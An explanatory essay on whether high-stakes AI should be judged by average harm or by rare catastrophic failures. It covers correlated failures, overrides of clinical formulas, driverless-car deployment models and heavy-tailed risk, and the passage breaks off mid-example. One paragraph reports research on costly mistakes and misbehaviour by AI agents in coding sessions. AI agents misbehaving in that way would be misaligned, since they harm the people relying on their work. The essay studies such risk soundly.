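# Judging AI in high-stakes work by average outcomes or by rare failures, and using exceptions to improve it

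## What the two standards measure

AI systems now drive cars, help diagnose patients and carry out financial transactions, where a mistake can injure or ruin someone. A system may cause less harm than the people it replaces but still occasionally fail in ways people would not. Researchers, regulators and buyers disagree about how to judge such a system. Some apply an average-outcome standard, judging the system by its mean effect on outcomes compared with what would happen without it. Others apply an outlier standard, judging it by its rarest and worst failures, whatever its mean effect. A third view relies on per-behaviour limits, each of which caps one kind of failure, such as passing a stopped school bus. A good overall record cannot offset a breach of any limit.

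The average-outcome standard requires a baseline to compare the system with. This is usually people doing the same task under the same conditions. For a patient who cannot reach a doctor, the baseline may be no service at all, so a system that performs worse than a good doctor can still be a large improvement. In debates about automated driving, the requirement that a system cause less harm overall than human drivers is called positive risk balance.

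### People, System A and System B

In an invented example, a task comes up a million times a year, and people doing it cause 2,000 serious harms a year. System A causes a steady 1,000. System B causes 100 in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 1% chance that a single fault causes 90,000 more. System B's mean is therefore also 1,000 (0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 90,100). The figures below leave out small chance variation from year to year.

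| Serious harms per year | People | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Year with the fault | no such fault | no such fault | 90,100 |
| Mean over many years | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean of the worst fifth of years | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,600 |

The two systems tie on the average-outcome standard, each causing half as much harm as the people do. System B ranks last on the outlier standard, below even the people. Applying per-behaviour limits would require specifying what kinds of failure caused the harms.

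In 99 years out of 100, System B looks ten times better than System A and twenty times better than people. In the remaining year, it does as much harm as people would do in 45 years. Nine-tenths of its average harm comes from an event that most of its users will never see. That event is also an exception, meaning a single case in which a system fails, or nearly fails, in a way people would not expect from its usual record.

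Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. System A has one triplet, an ordinary year (100%, 1,000 harms). System B has two, an ordinary year (99%, 100 harms) and a fault year (1%, 90,100 harms). A risk curve drawn from these triplets shows the probability of reaching each level of damage or worse. System A's curve stays at 100% up to 1,000 harms and then falls to zero. System B's curve falls to 1% just past 100 harms and stays there up to 90,100. This long, low stretch is the tail, the rare, extreme end of the range of possible outcomes.

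The mean is the area under the curve, which is 1,000 for both curves. Kaplan and Garrick argued that the risk is "not the mean of the curve, but the curve itself". More recently, Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also described a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes.

Some researchers who test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, now publish more than the mean result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also reports the worst result in testing and the mean of the worst fifth of results, which is the quantity in the table's last row. The worst result in testing can miss rare failures. Nine times in ten, a ten-year trial of System B would contain no year worse than an ordinary one.

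Real records can also be lopsided, though less so than System B's. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke estimated the cost of mistakes that AI agents made in 25,400 coding sessions at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total cost, and the costliest 10% for 57%. They warn that misbehaviour can become rarer while total harm grows. A small change to System B would produce this effect. Suppose an update halves the ordinary harms to 50 a year but doubles the chance of the fault to 2%. In 98 years out of 100, the system would look twice as safe to users, but its mean would rise from 1,000 to 1,850 harms a year.

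### Severity and correlated failure

Severity is how much harm a failure does, not how often it happens. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately measure how often agents built on 15 AI models break rules, such as the one against unauthorised changes to a customer's booking, and how bad the breaches are. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon" that averaging would hide.

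Their combined safety score is nevertheless 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. They credit this formula to Kaplan and Garrick, although Kaplan and Garrick called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk. The product is again a mean, and calculated from long-run figures it would be the same for System A and System B. Reporting probability and severity separately would not distinguish the systems either, provided each injured person is hurt equally badly. System B differs in that its harms happen together. Its failures are no more severe than System A's if each injured person counts as a failure, but if each fault counts as a failure, one of them has a severity of 90,000.

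Bad luck alone could not produce a year with 90,000 harms. If each of System A's million cases carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 32 and will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. For the total to reach 90,000, the cases must share a cause. This is called correlated failure, in which one fault affects many copies or cases of a system at once.

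Copies of the same software share the same defects, so their errors tend to be correlated. A small number of AI models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Correlated errors also make it less useful to ask elsewhere after a wrong decision, a problem that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) examines for firms that screen people with a common model. If three lenders each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten, all three will reject the same good applicant one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they run the same model.

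Buying models from different suppliers may not make their behavior independent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. A test that compares one deployment with a baseline would miss this danger, because it comes from how the deployments behave together.

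This does not make uniformity bad in itself. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object to condemning it by a quick analogy with agriculture. They do find that using a variety of algorithms has an informational advantage if the single algorithm is only about as good as each of its rivals. If it is clearly better, that advantage no longer settles whether variety is preferable. People do not fail independently either, since a wrong guideline can mislead a whole profession. The example makes people look slightly better than they are because it gives them no tail of rare, large failures.

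### Rates, counts and single cases

Arguments about AI errors often mix a rate per use, a count at scale and one vivid case. An article on Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results, includes all three. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports a test by the startup Oumi on 4,326 searches, in which 85% of the answers were right in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Because Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, the article estimates that the errors number tens of millions an hour. It opens with a data analyst in Toronto who searched for the date of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death and was told there were no credible reports of it.

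The rate had improved by the time the count of wrong answers was reported. The count seems to be based on the assumption that every search produces an overview. Google also disputes the test, saying that its questions contain mistakes and do not resemble real searches. Even a correct count would include many wrong answers that hurt nobody, such as one in the article that got the opening date of the Bob Marley Museum wrong by a year.

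The number of harms also grows with use, however good the system is. If System A handled ten million cases a year instead of one million, it would cause 10,000 harms. A newspaper could accurately report a tenfold rise, even though people doing the same work would have caused 20,000.

Even the rate of a rare event is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of the chatbot's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applies those rates to 800 million weekly users and arrives at 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change such figures substantially. A detector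 that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would add 400,000 people a week. More importantly, the figures count people who show signs of distress, and any product this widely used has distressed users. Estimating how many of them the chatbot made worse or better requires a baseline.

How strongly a vivid case supports one hypothesis over another depends on how much more likely the case is under the first. System A harms 1,000 people a year, System B harms 100 in an ordinary year, and people harm 2,000. A reporter could find a terrible story every year in all three, so finding one leaves almost as much uncertainty about their average harm as before. The details of the case may still matter a great deal if they reveal a fault that every copy of a system shares.

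### Why prevented harms stay invisible

People injured by System A can be identified and may sue, but people whom a human would have injured and System A did not are unaware of it. Holland (1986) explains why in general terms in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Let Yₜ(u) be the outcome for a person u under a treatment, here the AI system, and Y꜀(u) the outcome for the same person under the alternative. The system's effect on that person is Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

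The statistical solution is to compare groups instead of measuring the effect on each individual. The average effect is the mean of Yₜ minus the mean of Y꜀, and researchers can estimate each mean from a different group, provided the groups are comparable. For System A compared with people, the average effect is 0.001 − 0.002 = −0.001, or one fewer harm per thousand cases.

That average does not show who gains. Humans might have harmed all 1,000 of System A's victims anyway, in which case the system spares 1,000 people and harms nobody new. Or there may be no overlap between its victims and the people humans would have harmed, in which case it spares 2,000 people and harms 1,000 who would have been fine. The yearly totals are the same in both cases.

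Psychologists have long argued that people also care more about victims they can identify. In *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) cite the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, in which opponents could point to particular workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could point only to statistical job gains. Their two studies traced the effect mainly to the high proportion of those at risk whom a rescue can save. Recent replications cast doubt on the effect. Maier and colleagues found no support for it in a 2024 replication, listed in FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a different experiment with 2,003 participants and also failed to find it. Holland's point does not depend on the effect, because even an observer with no bias towards identifiable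 victims could not list the people a system had saved.

### Accuracy on a test and effect on outcomes

The example averages harms, whereas most published scores for AI systems measure the share of test tasks a system gets right. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, this success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of someone's files.

In medicine the two standards can give very different results. *The Average Patient Fallacy*, by MGH CLAI, a group at Massachusetts General Hospital, points out that standard training minimises the expected error across all patients, so rare conditions count for little. Suppose ten patients in a thousand have a rare and deadly disease. A system that misses all ten and gets everyone else right scores 99%, and so does one whose only errors are ten misjudged mild rashes. This is a sound objection to averages that treat every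 error alike, but it is much weaker against an average that weights each error by the harm it does, because the ten deaths would then count for far more than the ten rashes.

A single accuracy figure combines errors of omission and errors of commission, although their consequences for the patient may differ greatly. An error of omission is a failure to do something needed, such as ordering a test, and an error of commission is a harmful action, such as prescribing the wrong drug.

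A person can often also override a system, replacing its output with their own judgement, before the output affects the outcome. Overrides can catch the system's mistakes but also discard its correct answers. If a doctor overrides an AI every time the two disagree, patients will fare exactly as they would have without the AI, even if it is much more accurate than the doctor.

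## The case for judging AI by its average outcomes

The case for the average-outcome standard begins with the fact that people will be harmed whether or not a regulator approves the system. In the invented example, System A would seriously harm about 1,000 people next year if approved, while people doing the same work without it would harm about 2,000. The fact that System A would harm some people therefore cannot by itself be a reason to refuse it.

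System A should be compared with the available alternatives, which don't include a flawless system. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, notes that researchers test AI against actual human performance, whereas people debating whether to use it often picture an ideal professional. His example is a study of 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum, in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the doctors' answers. Collins read the doctors' answers and found them curt, averaging 52 words. They are a fair baseline for someone who would otherwise ask Reddit, but not for someone who has a doctor's appointment the next morning.

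Often nobody has measured the baseline properly. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) that doctors miss diagnoses at a high rate but that no one knows exactly how high.

The last step in the argument is that a regulator who could approve System A but waits a year is responsible for 1,000 avoidable harms. Mark Rosekind made a similar argument about driverless cars in 2016, when he headed the US road safety agency. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), he cited the previous year's 35,200 road deaths and asked how many more people would die because of waiting.

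Critics can reply that approving a system inflicts harm, possibly on people whom a human would have spared, while refusing one only allows harm. The best answer is to consider the choice before anyone knows who will be hurt. If a million people each need the task done once, each faces a 0.2% risk of harm if a human does it and a 0.1% risk if System A does. Everyone therefore has reason to prefer System A, including those it will harm. This answer fails if the average hides unequal risks. If System A halved total harm but tripled the risk for one group, members of that group could reasonably object.

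### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, tried to estimate how many lives would be lost by keeping driverless cars off the market until they are much safer than human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they compared US road deaths under different rules for admitting the cars to the consumer market. One rule admits them once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

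Their method is a simple model of how the cars spread and improve. In its documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves list what a user has to supply:

- how much driving would grow without the cars, and how the safety of ordinary cars would change
- when the cars arrive and how far they spread
- whether they lead people to travel more
- how safe they are at first and later
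- whether cars already on the road can receive improvements

The model then estimates deaths in each year with and without the cars.

Leaving out most of these inputs, self-driving cars save roughly D × s × a lives a year, where D is the number of deaths expected without them, s is the share of miles they drive, and a is how much safer they are than human drivers. If D is 37,000, about the US total for 2016, cars that drive 5% of the miles and are 10% safer save 185 lives a year, while cars that drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer save 26,640. An early launch therefore saves few lives at first, and most of its value comes from reaching the larger savings of later years sooner.

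Replacing the cars on the road takes decades, so an earlier start means that driverless cars will make up most of the traffic sooner. Early deployment also speeds up improvement. The software learns largely from the situations it encounters, and it encounters more of them when more cars drive on more kinds of road and in more kinds of weather. In 2017 developers had only small test fleets, mostly with safety drivers behind the wheel, so the software was gaining experience slowly.

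Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 possible futures. RAND describes a pair of them in detail:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with the average human driver | 10% better | nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-launch future, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late launch. Launching early saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 futures, and waiting did not save more in the long term in any of them. In some futures, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

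Kalra and Groves state that the model behind these figures calculates the consequences of the user's assumptions and does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. No such car had gone on sale to consumers by the end of 2020.

The result depends on the assumption that safety cannot improve quickly without wide deployment. Kalra and Groves found that waiting did little harm only in futures where it could, and they judged those futures implausible. If a developer could use simulation and a test fleet to go from 10% to 90% safer in two years, the stricter rule would delay the launch by only those two years, when the cars would have driven few miles anyway.

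The comparison also assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers when they go on sale. Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues question this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*. They expect automation to eliminate many crashes caused by drunk, distracted or reckless drivers, but doubt that it will prevent a large share of the crashes for which no driver is directly responsible. If developers deploy the cars without testing whether they can prevent such crashes, crashes could increase. The average driver is also a low baseline, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A sober, careful driver who switched to a car 10% safer than the average driver could be less safe. RAND itself noted that there was no accepted method for determining whether a car had passed either threshold.

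Public reaction could matter even more. Gustav Markkula, a transport researcher at the University of Leeds, told Professional Engineering that new kinds of accidents could make very few people accept the cars, even if they crashed less often than human drivers. Kalra accepted that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, perhaps leading to the greatest loss of life of all. The report therefore does not go as far as recommending launch at 10%. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes Kalra and Groves suggesting that a "middle ground" between slightly better and nearly perfect may save the most lives.

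RAND's two futures allow a rough estimate of how likely a backlash would have to be for a late launch to save more lives. Suppose a backlash would end the technology for good, so that an early launch saved nobody, and a late launch ran no such risk. The early launch would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47% (1 − 580,000/1,100,000). This threshold holds only if the figures for the two futures are about right.

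RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous-vehicle start-up, and had been an engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND said neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

### Formulas, experts and the broken leg

Psychologists have directly tested a much older version of the argument. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts by judgement, while in statistical prediction (also called mechanical or actuarial), a fixed rule combines them, for example by adding up weighted test scores. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in essentially all of them.

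By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, the evidence had grown to nearly 100 studies, with much the same result. In the largest count, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues later combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. Meehl put the share of studies favouring the clinicians lower, at no more than 5%, in a 1996 preface to his book that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

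In roughly half of the studies, neither method was clearly ahead. The evidence supports the modest claim that a formula usually matches or beats an expert who has the same facts. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer when the facts are the same, which experts often fail to do.

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that statistics about a group do not apply to an individual. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance. He is certain either to reoffend or not to, depending on the pattern of his own life. Meehl agreed that every case is unique. But an assessor who does not know all the causes still has to make a prediction, and one who predicts reoffending for 100 such people will be right about 80 times. To do better, the assessor needs information that identifies the other 20.

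Sometimes an expert knows an important fact that a formula leaves out. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If an observer then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, they should drop the formula's prediction, because the new fact is reliable, nearly decisive and missing from the formula. Psychologists still call such facts broken-leg cases.

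Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula identify too many exceptions, so more of their changes are wrong than right. This can happen even to an expert with real insight, for a simple arithmetical reason.

Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. Overriding a prediction reverses it, which corrects an error if the formula was wrong and creates one if it was right. An expert who overrides 100 predictions at random will correct about 10 errors and create about 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. Now suppose the expert's hunches are three times as likely to arise when the formula is wrong as when it is right. About 25 of 100 overrides will then be correct and 75 mistaken, so accuracy still falls to 85%. Overrides break even only if hunches are nine times as likely when the formula is wrong as when it is right. A broken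 leg easily meets that standard, but a vague sense that a patient is different probably does not.

The more accurate the formula, the stronger the evidence an expert needs to override it. If the formula is right 99% of the time, the expert's reason for overriding has to be 99 times as likely to occur when the formula is wrong as when it is right. At 99.9%, it has to be 999 times as likely. Doctors who keep overriding their software just as readily as it improves will do more damage with each new version.

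This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a formula classes a patient as healthy, and missing the disease would do 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary test, ordering the test is worthwhile whenever the chance that the formula is wrong exceeds about 2% (1/51). Weighting errors by severity can therefore justify cautious overrides even when most of them turn out to be unnecessary. The same reasoning does not support a doctor who overrides a warning of serious disease because the patient looks well.

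### The argument for autonomous AI in medicine

In August 2026 Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla applied this reasoning to current AI in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal JAMA. They were responding to a common view that AI should support doctors, not replace them. For example, the physician Robert Wachter expects doctors aided by AI to provide the best care and AI alone to become medicine's "economy class".

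The four authors expect the reverse for the cognitive parts of medicine. They write that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose their skills. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports their prediction that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" real medical workflows by 2030.

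The essay's most contentious claim is that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having doctors check its work is likely to make care worse. Many hospitals regard such checking as an obvious safeguard. Emanuel explained the reasoning to Southwick with the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and the better the AI gets, the more likely it is that a correction is a mistake. The essay also cites chess, where, by its account, computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers by 2017.

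The arithmetic of overrides supports the authors up to a point, but it does not show that every doctor in the loop does harm. A doctor who stepped in only for broken legs would improve on the AI alone. The authors' claim therefore depends on how doctors actually behave, and for evidence of that they rely on experiments comparing people, AI and the two together.

A broken leg also helps only if someone notices it. The oncologist Vinay Prasad found the essay's central claim plausible, but a reader who commented on his article objected that an expert had prepared the cases in these studies, making them complete and correct. Medical records in a real clinic contain old mistakes, and the doctor may be the only one trying to establish the facts. On this account, a doctor can seem useless in a study because the expert who prepared the cases has already done that work. The objection also applies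 to the older research on formulas, where a fair comparison gives both sides the same facts and tests only how well they combine them.

According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the paper arguing that AI may outperform doctors acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, that a few recent studies found doctors matching or beating AI, and that language models remain unpredictable in some circumstances. It attributes the shortage of real-world trials partly to the lack of rules for liability, regulation and payment. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the paper's claim "remains unproven" without such trials. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios that doctors have to remain in the loop "as it is today".

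Two authors stand to gain if readers accept the argument. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who has invested in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI companies. Prasad says many JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that he would welcome an independent rebuttal to every one. These interests are a reason to check how the authors chose their studies, but they do not affect the arithmetic of overrides, which anyone can verify.

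### Distrust after a machine's mistake

Emanuel does not expect the public to judge AI by its average outcomes. He told Southwick that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a related reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a person.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes makes people less willing to rely on it. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used real application data to predict how well business students had done. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Others saw how far off a statistical model's 15 forecasts were, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students,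 at a dollar for each forecast close enough to the truth.

The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who watched both forecasters saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing a person make larger errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

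The pattern held when participants chose between the model and a stranger, so it was not only due to pride in their own judgement. It also appeared when the task was ranking US states by number of airline passengers, in which people made nearly twice as much error as the model. The evidence from that task is slightly weaker, because in the first of two studies the effect was not statistically significant among participants who had seen the model outperform people. It was significant in the second, larger study, which repeated the first.

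Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable for anyone who had expected near perfection, since its forecasts for the business students missed by about 23 percentile points on average. But the participants' own forecasts missed by about 27. After seeing the model perform, people were about equally confident in the model and the human forecaster, and most still chose the human.

A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020), reports that people are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A hospital could therefore limit the damage from overrides by letting doctors adjust an AI's estimate within a narrow range and asking for a reason before they go beyond it.

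Outside the laboratory, however, distrust after a single machine error can be sound reasoning, because a software fault may be present in every copy, while one surgeon's mistake is weak evidence about other surgeons. Suppose an inspector picks a random case from System B, the invented system with the rare shared fault, and finds a harm. Harms are 901 times as common in a fault year as in an ordinary one (90,100 against 100), so the chance that this is a fault year rises from 1% to about 90%. Finding a harm in System A would not change the inspector's estimate of its risk, because its rate of harm is the same every year.

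A news story about a harm would usually be far weaker evidence than this random check, because reporters can find a harm to write about in any year. This defence of distrust also does not apply to the participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, because they saw both the human and the model make a run of ordinary errors on the same kind of case, and the model's errors were usually smaller.

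Someone who accepts the average-outcome standard should share the inspector's alarm, because the standard concerns the harm to expect from now on. After the random check, that figure is about 81,000 for a full year of System B, against 2,000 for people. System B's average over many years is still 1,000, but citing that average as a reason to keep the system running would ignore what the check found.

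## The case for judging AI by its worst failures

Supporters of the average-outcome standard reply that a mean weighted by the severity of each failure already counts catastrophes. In the invented example, the rare shared fault accounts for 900 of System B's mean of 1,000 harms a year. If 90,000 injuries at once overwhelmed the hospitals, so that each did twice the damage, an assessor could count them double. That would raise System B's mean to 1,900, far worse than System A's and barely better than people's.

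Supporters of the outlier standard therefore need a better argument than that averages ignore disasters. They can still argue that rare losses make the true mean very hard to observe, that later gains cannot make up for some losses, and that a reasonable person may prefer a steady harm to a gamble with the same mean.

### Rare losses that dominate the average

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme outcomes, though rare, are frequent enough to account for much of the total. A common example is the Pareto distribution, which economists use to describe wealth. A lower tail index means a heavier tail. With a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.1, the probability that an outcome exceeds x is 1/x^1.1.

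Suppose the harm done by each failure of an AI system follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an index of 1.1. Half of the failures do less than 1.9 units of harm, but one in a thousand does more than 530, and one in a million more than 280,000. The mean is the index divided by the index minus 1, which is 1.1/0.1, or 11.

About 93% of failures do less harm than this mean. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a similar figure, 92%, for the distribution behind the "80/20" rule. The average of a large sample is usually below the mean too. With 1,000 recorded failures, it will be below 11 about nine times in ten.

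The missing harm lies in failures larger than any in the record. *What You See and What You Don't See* (Taleb, 2020) gives a formula for the share of the true mean that lies beyond the largest outcome in a sample. For a large sample of n outcomes from a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the expected share is Γ(2 − 1/α) × n^(1/α − 1), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The last column below applies this formula to the example.

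| Failures on record | Typical observed mean (true mean 11) | Share of the true mean beyond the worst failure on record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 5 | 63% |
| 1,000 | about 6 | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | about 8 | 27% |

An occasional sample contains an enormous failure and overestimates the average harm by enough to offset the underestimates from all the others, but an assessor usually has only one sample. If people fail just as often at the same task and do 8 units of harm per failure, an assessor with 1,000 AI failures on record would probably conclude that the AI was safer, even though it would do over a third more harm.

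Real disasters can be this lopsided. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from 429 BC to COVID-19. The average death toll was 4.9 million, while the median was 76,000. The data suggested a tail so heavy that, without an upper limit on deaths, the mean would be infinite, as it is for a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less. Since no epidemic can kill more people than are alive, Cirillo and Taleb added that limit to their model and estimated a mean of 7 million, over 40% above the observed average.

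Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the data and found that they could equally have come from a log-normal distribution, which has a thinner tail and a finite mean. The observed average would still be much too low, because Corral's fitted curve has a mean of about 11 million deaths even when cut off at the current world population.

Heavy tails are a reason to distrust an observed average, but they do not show that the average is the wrong standard. An assessor who knew that the AI's true mean was 11 could still reject it by comparing that mean with the human figure of 8.

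The argument also depends on the task. Cirillo and Taleb class car accidents as thin-tailed because no single crash can account for much of a year's deaths. In the Pareto example, the worst 1% of failures cause 66% of the harm, while in the coding sessions that Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke studied, the worst 1% account for 20% of the cost. But those sessions are weak evidence about disasters, because a record of ordinary work cannot include a disaster that has not happened yet.

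### Losses that later gains cannot repay

A company that loses money one year can earn it back the next, unless the loss bankrupts it. Mathematicians who study gambling and insurance call a loss that ends the game "ruin". Small risks of ruin add up when people take them repeatedly. With a 0.1% chance of ruin each year, the chance of ruin within a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, and within a thousand years it is about 63%.

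An average can mislead here if the assessor records ruin as one very bad year, because ruin also removes every good year that would have followed. Suppose a technology produces one unit of benefit a year and could do so for 1,000 years, but carries a 0.1% chance each year of ending everything. Ruin in the first year would lose about 1,000 units, so the expected loss from that year's risk is 0.1% of 1,000, or 1 unit, which cancels the year's benefit. An average that includes the lost future can therefore account for irreversible loss, provided that future is finite and someone can put a value on it.

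In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject this kind of calculation for global ruin. They reason that harm lasting forever is infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They conclude that society should refuse an action that may cause such harm unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe.

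Refusing an action can also carry a risk of ruin. An AI system that might cause a global catastrophe might also help stop a pandemic that would otherwise cause one. If ruin counts as infinite harm, both options have infinite expected harm, and the calculation cannot rank them. One could choose the option with the lower chance of ruin, but then no ordinary benefit, however large, could justify even a slightly higher chance.

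Taleb and colleagues also say that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This follows only if the risk stays high enough for long enough. If the annual risk starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the total chance of ruin never reaches 0.2%. Their argument is therefore weaker against a risk that engineers can quickly reduce than against one that will persist.

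They intend the principle for a narrow class of cases. For local harm that does not spread, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and they put nuclear energy closer to that category than genetically modified crops. Irreversibility alone is no reason to prefer a doctor to an AI system, because doctors also cause patients' deaths. The argument applies when an AI system could destroy something that the human alternative could not.

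### Caring about the spread as well as the mean

Many people would choose System A over System B, even though both have the same mean. Expected utility theory, the usual theory of rational choice, ranks options by the average value, or utility, of their outcomes. It can explain why someone refuses a fair bet for money, since an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. This explanation is harder to apply to injuries, because the thousandth person hurt suffers as much as the first.

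The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different theory, in which a rational person may give extra weight to what happens in the worse cases. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, calls it risk-weighted expected utility. For an option with two possible outcomes, the formula is:

value = u₁ + r(p) × (u₂ − u₁)

Here u₁ is the utility of the worse outcome, u₂ is the utility of the better one, and p is the probability of the better one. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) is smaller than p, so the formula gives less weight to the possible improvement on the worse outcome than expected utility does. Buchak's example of such a function is r(p) = p².

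If each harm has a utility of −1, System B's worse outcome is −90,100 and its better outcome, which has probability p = 0.99, is −100. Its value is −90,100 + 0.9801 × 90,000, or −1,891. This is the expected result for the worse of two independent years of running System B. The table shows the same values as harms, with a more cautious function, r(p) = p³, in the last column.

| | Mean harms | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p³ |
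|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| System B | 1,000 | 1,891 | 2,773 |
| People | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Both cautious functions favour System A over System B. With p², System B still beats people, and it falls behind them only when the exponent is above about 2.1. Risk aversion can therefore decide between two otherwise equal systems without justifying a return to human work. Someone who wants to reject System B has to say how much caution is reasonable.

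According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the most widely discussed objection to theories of this kind is that such caution makes people inconsistent over time. *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (Briggs 2015) points out that people who follow risk-weighted theories can end up with a plan that is worse than an available alternative in every possible state of the world.

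An example with r(p) = p² shows how this can happen. A health service has a 50% chance of getting funding that will save 150 lives. If it doesn't get the funding, it will use one of two AI systems. The safe one saves 100 lives for certain, while the risky one has an 80% chance of saving 150 and otherwise saves nobody.

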